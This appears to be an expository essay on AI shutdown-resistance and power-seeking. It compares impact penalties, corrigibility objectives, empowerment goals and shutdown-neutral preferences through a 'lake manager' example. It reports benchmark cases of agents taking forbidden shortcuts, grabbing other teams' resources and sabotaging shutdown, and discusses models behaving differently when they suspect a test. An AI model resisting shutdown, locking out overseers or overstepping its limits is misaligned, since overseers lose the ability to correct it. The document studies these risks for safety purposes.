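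Research on idealised curious agents supports part of this argument. In 2011, Laurent Orseau described a knowledge-seeking agent that gets no outside reward and whose only goal is to find out what kind of environment it is in. Two years later, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to environments with random events by having the agent maximise its expected information gain. They showed that this agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it can't escape.

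Orseau and Mark Ring also considered what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. An agent that wants reward might feed itself false signals of success. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to, because signals it has written itself can't teach it about the world. It would therefore have reason to keep observing real things and not destroy them before it had learned what it could.

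But this reason holds only while there is enough left to learn. Suppose the lake manager values only information and can run only one test of the lake's state. A gentle sample gives 0.19 bits and the hard test gives 1 bit, but the hard test has a 20% chance of ending all further learning from the lake. The manager should choose the gentle sample only if it expects to learn more than about 4 bits from the living lake later. If the lake's state is the only thing left to learn, it should choose the hard test.

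People could teach an AI far more than 4 bits, so a curious AI might well keep some of them alive. However, Musk's comparison with Mars leaves out the most important alternatives. The AI would also compare ordinary human life with other uses of the same land, energy and material, including laboratories, computers and more controlled ways of studying people. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI risk, makes this objection, arguing that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to discover truths.

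An AI that found people fascinating might not treat them well. Scientists keep mice in cages partly because mice are interesting and cages make experiments easier to control. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* suggests that an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. It also argues that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it human values, so aiming for curiosity instead wouldn't avoid the main technical difficulty.

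An AI may learn more about people by confining them than by leaving them free, and the difference can be measured in bits. Suppose it wants to know which of two equally likely explanations of some human behaviour is correct. Watching people live freely identifies the right one three times in four, which gives 0.19 bits, while confining them for an experiment always identifies it, which gives 1 bit. An AI that values only information will confine them. An AI that also values their freedom will leave them alone if it values that freedom more than the extra 0.81 bits.

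## Limiting the agent's influence and protecting other people's

An AI will protect people's freedom as an objective only if its designer included it and gave it enough weight. Designers can't list everything an agent might damage, so some have looked for more general limits. An agent can lose reward for changing what it is able to do, put people's control above its task, have the goal of empowering people, or have no preference about how long it keeps running.

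### Penalising changes in ability

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP). Serious damage usually affects many goals. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one, even if its designer has so far given it the wrong one.

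The method has three steps:

1. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s.
2. The agent compares each Q with what it could achieve after doing nothing (∅), and adds up the differences, counting gains and losses alike.
3. It divides this sum by the total it could achieve after doing nothing, multiplies by a strength λ, and subtracts the result from its reward R.

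adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the lake manager's designer forgot the fish, the drinking water, the flood storage and the recreation, and rewards the manager only for applying the right treatment. The auxiliary goals are to apply the right treatment and to keep ducks on the lake, and the manager has one last chance to run a test. The original formula assumes that the agent can see the state, so the figures below are expected values.

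| Query | Right treatment | Ducks | Total change | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gentle sample | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.17λ |
| Hard test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.33λ |

Without a penalty, the manager runs the hard test. If λ is between 0.3 and 1.5, it takes the gentle sample, which also protects the fish, although protecting them is not part of its task or its auxiliary goals. If λ is above 1.5, it doesn't test at all, because learning counts as a gain in ability and is penalized. It avoids testing only because this is its last chance to test. If it could take the same sample next week, taking it now would not change what it could achieve.

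Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent gets better at the right task. They do this to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to switch it off, stopping them leaves it better able to pursue its auxiliary goals than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would let it evade the people who want to correct it.

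Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back afterwards. The standard version used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67, but five goals were enough to prevent side effects. The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. When λ was above 1, it never finished by reaching the goal, because doing so ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary score to zero, which brought a penalty of λ against a reward of 1.

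*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a set of more complicated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects, and the extra computation was modest.

These results showed that an agent can avoid damage nobody has listed, but they didn't show that it will avoid seeking power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledged that it doesn't reliably prevent power-seeking. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusted λ during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after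 safe ones.

### What counts as no change

The penalty depends on what the agent compares its action with, and each obvious baseline can lead to strange behaviour.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward for changes it didn't cause. A manager that started work in January might hold back the lake's spring rise to keep the water at its January level.

If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own successes. Suppose the fish would have died in a drought, and the manager earns a reward for saving them. The living fish are a lasting difference from the baseline, so once the manager has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by letting them die.

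AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but comparing only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the difference between staying on and being off is about 250. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model of the world to compare the results after the agent has followed either choice with several steps of doing nothing.

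Doing nothing can also be the dangerous option. If the lake's gates need constant adjustment during a flood, a manager that prevents the flood changes what it can achieve far more than one that allows it, and so receives a larger penalty.

A more basic limitation is that AUP preserves the agent's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts this with approaches that consider other agents. If the manager changes the password on the operator's control panel when the operator wasn't going to use it, the manager can still do everything it could before. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the operator has lost control of the lake.

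### Putting people's control above the task

Caring about people's welfare may not protect their control either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a correct welfare goal has no reason to destroy people, but may still have a reason to manage the few who can overrule it. If 10,000 people use the lake and their welfare counts equally, harm to one operator has a ten-thousandth of the total weight, so a slight improvement for everyone else could outweigh it. Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes, because such an agent benefits from being overruled.

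Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives people's control its own objectives and ranks them above the task. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Deference: wait for approval before acting.
2. Switch access: keep the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: say nothing false.
4. Low impact: avoid irreversible changes, using a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs.
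5. The task.

Nayebi enforces the order with a weighted sum whose weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart. If the task score can't exceed B in either direction, three conditions must hold:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest loss on the impact score that the agent must never accept for the sake of the task. For the lake, B is 3, and c could be 0.2, the risk of the hard test. Weights of 51, 33, 32, 31 and 1 then meet all three conditions. An agent that acts without approval goes from +1 to −1 on deference, which lowers its total by 102, more than the 64 + 31 + 6 = 101 it could gain at most from truthfulness, impact and the task together.

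The main theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. Under the best policy, the agent always waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible impact, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds even if the person makes mistakes or knows less than the agent.

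The guarantee comes from rewarding deference directly and giving it enough weight. Nayebi contrasts the design with methods that merge everything into one learned reward, but a fixed weighted sum is still a single utility function, so keeping the objectives separate doesn't produce the guarantee.

Nayebi also proves that an agent that always defers can still do harm. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. An operator who can't recognise a bad treatment doesn't meet the first assumption.

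The guarantee weakens when the agent has to learn its objectives. For a single round,

P(failure) ≤ (planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs measure how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions. Suppose each of the four safety scores could be off by 0.01. With the lake's weights, the right-hand side is about 35, so the bound says nothing about a probability. Multiplying the first four weights by ten brings it down to about 2, which is still useless, because larger weights also magnify the errors. A real agent might fail much less often than this worst case allows, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

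The extension to many rounds is weaker still. It covers agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same five objectives. But its conditions on the weights can all hold only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1, which means each round counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before. Even at 0.1, one factor in the bound on failure exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the extension gives no useful guarantee for a manager that plans for ten seasons.

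Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether a hacked version will ever break the rules. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The main practical drawback is delay. The manager has to get approval for each treatment, and the lake goes untreated while the operator is away. An operator who gets hundreds of routine requests may also stop reading them, and the proof of benefit assumes a careful overseer.

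### Making people's power the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent whose goal is to increase people's power. It doesn't try to find out what anyone currently wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates how well the person could achieve each one, allowing for human mistakes. The calculation has four steps:

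1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate the probability C that the person would achieve it.
2. Combine one person's goals into that person's power in bits, I = log₂ Σ C².
3. Combine the people into a total, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.
4. Combine the totals over time, counting later power for less and penalising large swings.

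The agent then favours actions that lead to more long-term power, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure may have left something out.

Suppose the operator's possible goals are high water and low water. A gate that always obeys gives the operator log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Because the measure squares the probabilities, a gate that obeys three times in four gives only log₂(2 × 0.75²) ≈ 0.17 bits, and one that moves at random gives log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. A lamp with eight colours adds nothing unless the designer lists the colours as goals. The measure therefore avoids the main weakness of empowerment, but its result depends on which goals the designer lists.

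Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and the square the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square this was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the formulas from axioms and works out how the agent would behave in simple models, without new experiments. For example, the agent would limit the number of options it offers, because too many cause mistakes. It would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, asking once raises the chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, after a small discount for delay. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

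Confirmation also helps with an old objection to maximising people's options, that people often want to use an option up. An autopilot that puts too much weight on keeping a pilot's options open may go on hovering when the pilot is trying to land. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the agent may delay an irreversible order but eventually obeys, because a person who can never get an order carried out can't achieve the goal behind it.

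### Whose power, and who decides

Someone has to decide whose power counts. With ξ = 1, the formula protects a person's last choice between two options from one other person's gain. If two people have 1 bit each, nothing the second gains can make up for the first losing that bit. But if there are three people, large enough gains for the other two can. In general, protecting one person against gains by k others who start with 1 bit each requires

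k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Protecting one of the lake's 10,000 users against all the others would require a ξ of at least 13.3. The total would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and the agent might neglect everyone else.

The formula also doesn't define who counts as a person. Heitzig and Potham expect the same difficulty in any approach that adds up people's interests. They have not yet studied how one person's power affects another's, which matters on a lake where one user can pollute everyone's water.

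Another objection is that such an agent would be paternalistic. According to Heitzig and Potham, it would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected them not to do so. It might mislead people about how others will behave if the truth would make them worse at coordinating. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether these behaviors are undesirable, since the agent would engage in them only when doing so increased people's total power.

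That defence relies on the agent's own estimates. When the manager's estimate of its own usefulness is wrong, the manager is most likely to disable the destroy button by mistake, and an operator who thinks the manager does more harm than good most needs the button. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, and warn that an agent could form a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world.

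### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown without giving the agent good values. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition known as POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. A manager with such preferences can prefer a good season to a bad one, and two good seasons to two bad ones, but has no preference between one season and two. In practice, it would choose between them at random.

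These preferences are incomplete, like those of the manager that followed only Pareto dominance. Clark notes that the argument that overseers threaten any goal does not apply to such agents, because it assumes complete preferences.

Real agents can rarely choose how long they run. They can only make some lengths more likely than others, so the proposal needs the further assumption that an agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel.

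Suppose the manager will run for either one season or two, and resisting shutdown takes effort that lowers its total by 0.1.

| Choice | Total after one season | Total after two seasons | Chance of running for two seasons | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 2 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9 | 1.9 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, since 1.8 is more than 1.1. A manager with Thornley's preferences compares the totals for each length separately. Resisting is worse in both columns, so the manager allows shutdown. The same reasoning applies if the manager has a bad goal, such as making paperclips.

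*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in grid worlds where the agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. The agents got less reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. For the training to work, an agent must not be able to see or remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the chosen lengths, which is at most 1 bit for two lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its game. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

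Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random and collects every coin gets a perfect score, but it collects 50.5 coins on average, compared with 100 for an ordinary agent that always chooses the long game. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

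People can avoid some of this loss by deciding for themselves how long the agent runs. For example, the operator can renew the manager's power supply, so the manager doesn't have to care about it. The loss remains where only the agent can keep itself running.

Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An agent that cares about people's preferences, or about the results of its actions, can treat a request to shut down as evidence that something has gone wrong, and may want to comply. This is a good reply for agents with roughly the right values. Thornley intends the proposal as a further safeguard in case training has failed to produce those values.

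The proposal has gaps. A manager might build a pumping station on top of the off switch because that is the best site, and so block shutdown without using any extra resources to do so. It might treat surviving an attempt to resist shutdown as evidence of its own strength, and so expect better results from a run of that length. It might also build a helper that lacks its unusual preferences, although copying itself would usually be easier. The condition concerns only the length of the run, so a manager that allows shutdown at any time could still take water and equipment from its neighbours every season, if this helps it get more done in a run of any given length.

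### If the operator wants to take over the lake

Suppose the operator who is right 60% of the time wants to take over after one gentle sample. As before, handing over is worth 2.6 to the manager and staying in charge is worth 2.75. The manager can lock the operator out, but doing so reduces the value of staying in charge by 0.05, to 2.7. Without any of the methods above, the manager locks the operator out, because 2.7 is still more than 2.6.

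Suppose AUP's auxiliary goals are high water and low water, and the operator would set each level half the time. If the manager does nothing and the operator takes over, the manager can expect 0.5 on each goal. Locking the operator out raises both values to 1, a total change of 1, so the penalty is λ, and the manager hands over if λ is above 0.1. But if the takeover is still a week away, there is no difference one step ahead between locking the operator out now and doing it later. The penalty is then zero, so the manager locks the operator out.

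With Nayebi's weights, the manager would gain 0.1 on the task by resisting but lose 102 on deference, so it hands over. It also has a reason to tell the operator the sample's result, because this improves the treatment.

A manager that protects people's power has to consider the other users. Suppose the operator has 0 bits of power and would gain 1 from a takeover, while each of 100 residents has 1 bit. If ξ = 1 and only the current season counts, the manager prefers the takeover when each resident would lose less than about 0.014 bits. The manager is more likely to accept a temporary takeover than its own permanent removal.

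Thornley's condition works if the operator switches the manager off. If the operator takes control of the gates but leaves the manager running to monitor the water, the manager runs for just as long as it would have otherwise. It can then directly compare the results of keeping and losing control of the gates, and it locks the operator out.

| Method | Operator switches the manager off | Operator takes the gates but leaves the manager running |
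|---|---|---|
| None | Resists | Resists |
| AUP | Hands over if λ is high enough and it looks far enough ahead | The same |
| People's control above the task | Hands over | Hands over if its objectives cover the gates as well as the off switch |
| People's power as the goal | May resist if removal is permanent | Hands over unless other people lose too much |
| No preference about length | Hands over | Resists |

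The methods differ again if the operator wants control of the lake to run the hard test. Nayebi's manager would warn the operator truthfully and then hand over control. A manager with Thornley's preferences would allow the operator to switch it off, and one with AUP would stand aside if λ was above 0.2. A manager that protects people's power might refuse, because people would permanently lose many options if the lake died. Its refusal could save the lake if it is right about the risk, but the operator can't overrule it if it is wrong.

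## Testing how trained agents make these trade-offs

We can easily predict whether the lake manager will hand over control because we know its utility function. Nobody has written down the utility function of a trained agent such as a language model, and its preferences may not be consistent enough for one to describe them. Testers have to infer what the agent values from its choices, and a single choice is weak evidence. An agent that refuses the hard test could be protecting the fish or its own access, or it could have learned to avoid anything that sounds destructive.

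### A test on the lake

Testers can learn more from the agent's switching point, the highest risk at which it still prefers the hard test to one gentle sample. To find it, they present the same decision many times with different stated risks. They then change one other feature of the lake and repeat the process.

The table shows the switching points of three ideal managers. One values only the right treatment, one also values the four other objectives, and one values those four only while it is the one managing the lake.

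| Version of the test | Treatment only | Living lake | Own management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lake | 25% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Disused quarry, where only the treatment matters | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Original lake for ten seasons, with a new gentle sample each season | 12.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hard test endangers the manager and not the lake | Any risk | Any risk | 12.5% |

In the last version, a failed test burns out the manager's computer, but the operator still receives the result, applies the right treatment and looks after the lake just as well.

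Only the last version can show whether a manager cares about the lake or about its own position. A manager that cares about the lake accepts any risk to itself, since the operator will finish the job. If a manager values its position at v, it switches at a risk of 0.25/v. Switching at 5% would therefore mean that it values its position at 5, more than everything the lake can provide.

To measure how the number of objectives affects the switching point, testers can start with the quarry alone and add fish, drinking water, flood storage and recreation one at a time. A manager that values a living lake should switch at 25% with only the quarry, then at 16.7%, 12.5%, 10% and 8.3% as each objective is added. If the switching point stops falling after the second addition, the manager may be ignoring the later objectives. If it is already 8.3% with only the quarry, the manager is protecting something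 that isn't on the list or following a general rule of caution.

The ten-season version changes both the length of the task and the number of later queries, so testers also need a ten-season version with only one gentle sample in total. In that version, the switching point should return to 8.3%.

Three further checks rule out other explanations:

- Tell the manager the lake's state in advance. The hard test is then useless, and a manager that still runs it isn't trying to improve the treatment.
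- Offer a survey that counts the pebbles on the shore but has a 1% chance of destroying the lake. A manager that accepts may value knowledge for its own sake.
- Ask the manager what someone with stated weights should do. If it gets this wrong, its switching points may reflect poor arithmetic and not its values.

A real agent will choose the hard test in some share of runs rather than switch at an exact risk, so testers need many runs of each version. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, a tester who does only three will miss it about six times out of seven. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

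An average score doesn't show whether an agent keeps its objectives in balance over many seasons. An agent that scores 0.8 on all five objectives has the same average as one that scores 1 on four and lets the fish die. An agent that looks after the fish for 40 seasons and then neglects them for ten also averages 0.8 on fish. Testers should therefore record each objective in each season and check whether the agent drifts towards a single objective.

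### Language models and forbidden shortcuts

The closest existing experiment to this design is the benchmark in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026), which gave language-model agents seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could cut usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team. Other tasks tested whether agents would interfere with a planned shutdown or use an account with more computing power than their own.

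Each task had eight versions, most of which changed one condition from the baseline. Ten models attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the main score didn't depend on what the agent said about its reasons. The paper reports most effects as differences, and the counts below are calculated from them.

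| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Agent is watched | 6 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the policy allowed it. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs (2%).

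The fall from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped being useful is good evidence that usefulness affects what these agents do, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, but most agents still didn't take the shortcut. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

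The lack of any effect from higher stakes is harder to interpret. Agents completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, so making success more important gave them little extra reason to take a shortcut. The benchmark had no version that combined critical stakes with a blocked route, where the stakes would matter most. Changing only one thing at a time can miss the effects of such combinations, so testers should also try some changes together on the lake, such as many objectives and a long future.

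The models differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. If those runs were independent, zero cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, or 18,000 incidents in a million tasks.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also repeated some of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that the official route was blocked. A tester who leaves an agent no acceptable way to stop may therefore overestimate how often it would break the rules in a well-run workplace.

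These experiments provide less evidence about how agents choose between learning and later access. Each task mainly put one assignment in conflict with a rule, the sessions were short, and the agent couldn't permanently harm anything outside the test. The results can't show whether an agent becomes more careful when more of its objectives depend on the same system.

InstrumentalEval, an earlier benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies more on what models write. It has 76 tasks in six groups based on the classic convergent drives, and another language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applied it to successive versions of the OLMo-3 model. Because the score depends on the judge, the paper also measured how often two judge models agreed. Agreement makes the score more reliable, but a model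 that writes about avoiding shutdown might not try to avoid it when it has real tools.

### Measuring influence from transcripts

Another approach measures how much influence an agent has without deciding in advance which actions to look for. In September 2025, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced a method called EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment, the influence an agent actually exerts, from records of what it saw and did. The method has three steps:

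1. Convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that "the gate is open" and "the gate stands open" come out nearly the same.
2. Train two predictors to pick the agent's real later observation out of a group that includes observations from other runs. One predictor sees only the current observation, while the other also sees the agent's action.
3. Average the advantage that comes from seeing the action. This estimates how many bits the action carried into the future.

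Song and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the method's estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

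They then studied GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of realistic web-browsing tasks. Models with more empowerment generally earned more reward in three of the four areas, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The online shop showed no such relationship, where the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. The correlation across all WebArena results was only 0.39. The four models are also well behind current ones.

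Some agents scored high on estimated empowerment through behaviour that didn't help with their tasks. Qwen2.5-32B often raised its score by visiting unrelated websites. In a customer-service test about retail orders, smaller models appeared to have more influence than a larger one because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. The measure has the same weakness with the eight-colour lamp, which adds bits of empowerment but no useful control.

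Song and colleagues also examined a version of the shop in which the agent had to log in before it could work. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones (true empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates contain errors). The method could therefore help monitors notice when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody had listed that action in advance.

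But the task required the agent to log in, so gaining access doesn't show that it wanted access for its own sake. To test this, the lake's designers could offer two equally good ways to apply a treatment, one of which also gives the manager control of a neighbouring lake. If the manager regularly chose the extra control, even after testers swapped the order and wording of the options, that would be better evidence that it prefers influence.

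Effective empowerment also does not count power that an agent has but does not use, such as control of gates it never moves. A search for agents that protect their future access therefore has to examine what they could do as well as what they do.

### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

In April 2026, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues proposed in *Active Inference* to use empowerment as a measure of agency. They distinguished three versions. Objective empowerment uses the real effects of an agent's actions. Subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent expects. True empowerment is what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and the limits its own goals place on its choices. They have no working definition of true empowerment yet, so their calculations use the other two.

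Their example is a simulated maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can enter an arm immediately or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can never leave. The agent knows the rules, so its objective and subjective empowerment are equal.

| Situation | Results the agent can tell apart | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2: an arm or the cue | 1 |
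| After visiting the cue | 3: cheese, shock or the cue | 1.585 |
| Inside an arm | 1 | 0 |

At the start, the two arms count as one option because the agent doesn't know which holds the cheese. The cue provides 1 bit of information and turns them into two different options, so learning increases influence. Entering an arm also reveals where the cheese is, but by then the agent can't use that information.

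An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then takes the cheese. Its actions never vary, so its actual empowerment is zero, even though it behaves sensibly. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured what the agent could do if it chose freely. They also found that the result depends on how one describes the maze. In a standard version with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, so the cue can't raise it.

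The simulation didn't include a language model. Applying the idea to one would be difficult because testers can't directly observe the effects it expects, but they can look for indirect evidence. Suppose they disconnect the manager's gate controls without telling it, then offer it a better treatment in return for giving up the controls. If it refuses, it probably believes that the controls work and values them more than the better treatment. This explanation becomes more likely if it accepts the offer after learning that the controls are disconnected.

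### Instructions, role-play and suspicion

An agent may do something that looks like power-seeking because it misread its instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite studies in which models often sabotaged a shutdown while working on simple maths problems. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda in July 2025 found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. If the lake manager is told to finish the treatment and also to allow shutdown, it may be unclear which order takes priority. Testers should state the priority clearly and check whether the behaviour continues.

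A prompt can also suggest the behaviour that testers are looking for. Mia Hopman and colleagues found in March 2026 that models rarely schemed in realistic scenarios, but the results were very sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the models to act independently. If testers told the manager that nothing matters more than its own survival, its resistance to shutdown would be poor evidence about its ordinary preferences. The result would still be useful, since a careless customer could write the same prompt.

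Role-play is harder to rule out. A model that reads a dramatic story about an AI facing deletion may continue it as such stories usually go. Testers can use a duller setting, with ordinary files, policies and deadlines. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this, but they acknowledge that it may not be enough if playing a character is fundamental to how language models work. Even an agent that is only playing a part could do damage if it has access to real gates.

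A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts (0.65%), but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, good results could be almost meaningless. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut half the time when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see the shortcut in only 2% of runs. Suspicion could also make the model take the shortcut more often, if it does what it thinks the testers expect.

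The effect on safety depends on whether the model suspects a test just as much in ordinary use. If it does, its behaviour in tests may still be a good guide. Testers can check this by keeping the decision the same and changing only the signs of a test, such as implausible names or unusually convenient opportunities. They can also compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who search for failures.

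Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased models for the UK AI Security Institute. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, testers will also find it harder to tell whether the model suspected it was being tested.

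### When an agent is safe because it is weak

These uncertainties affect judgements about models already in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across many situations. It lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes.

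METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and had less access to information than Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Their review is therefore a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence, without new experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

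Part of Anthropic's argument is about what its models can do. Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from an agent today, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would choose if it could do more. A lake manager that can't lock the operator out will hand over control no matter what it values. If an upgrade let it lock the operator out, its good record would become much less reassuring. Testers would then have to measure its switching points again, because it had no real choice about staying in charge during the earlier tests.
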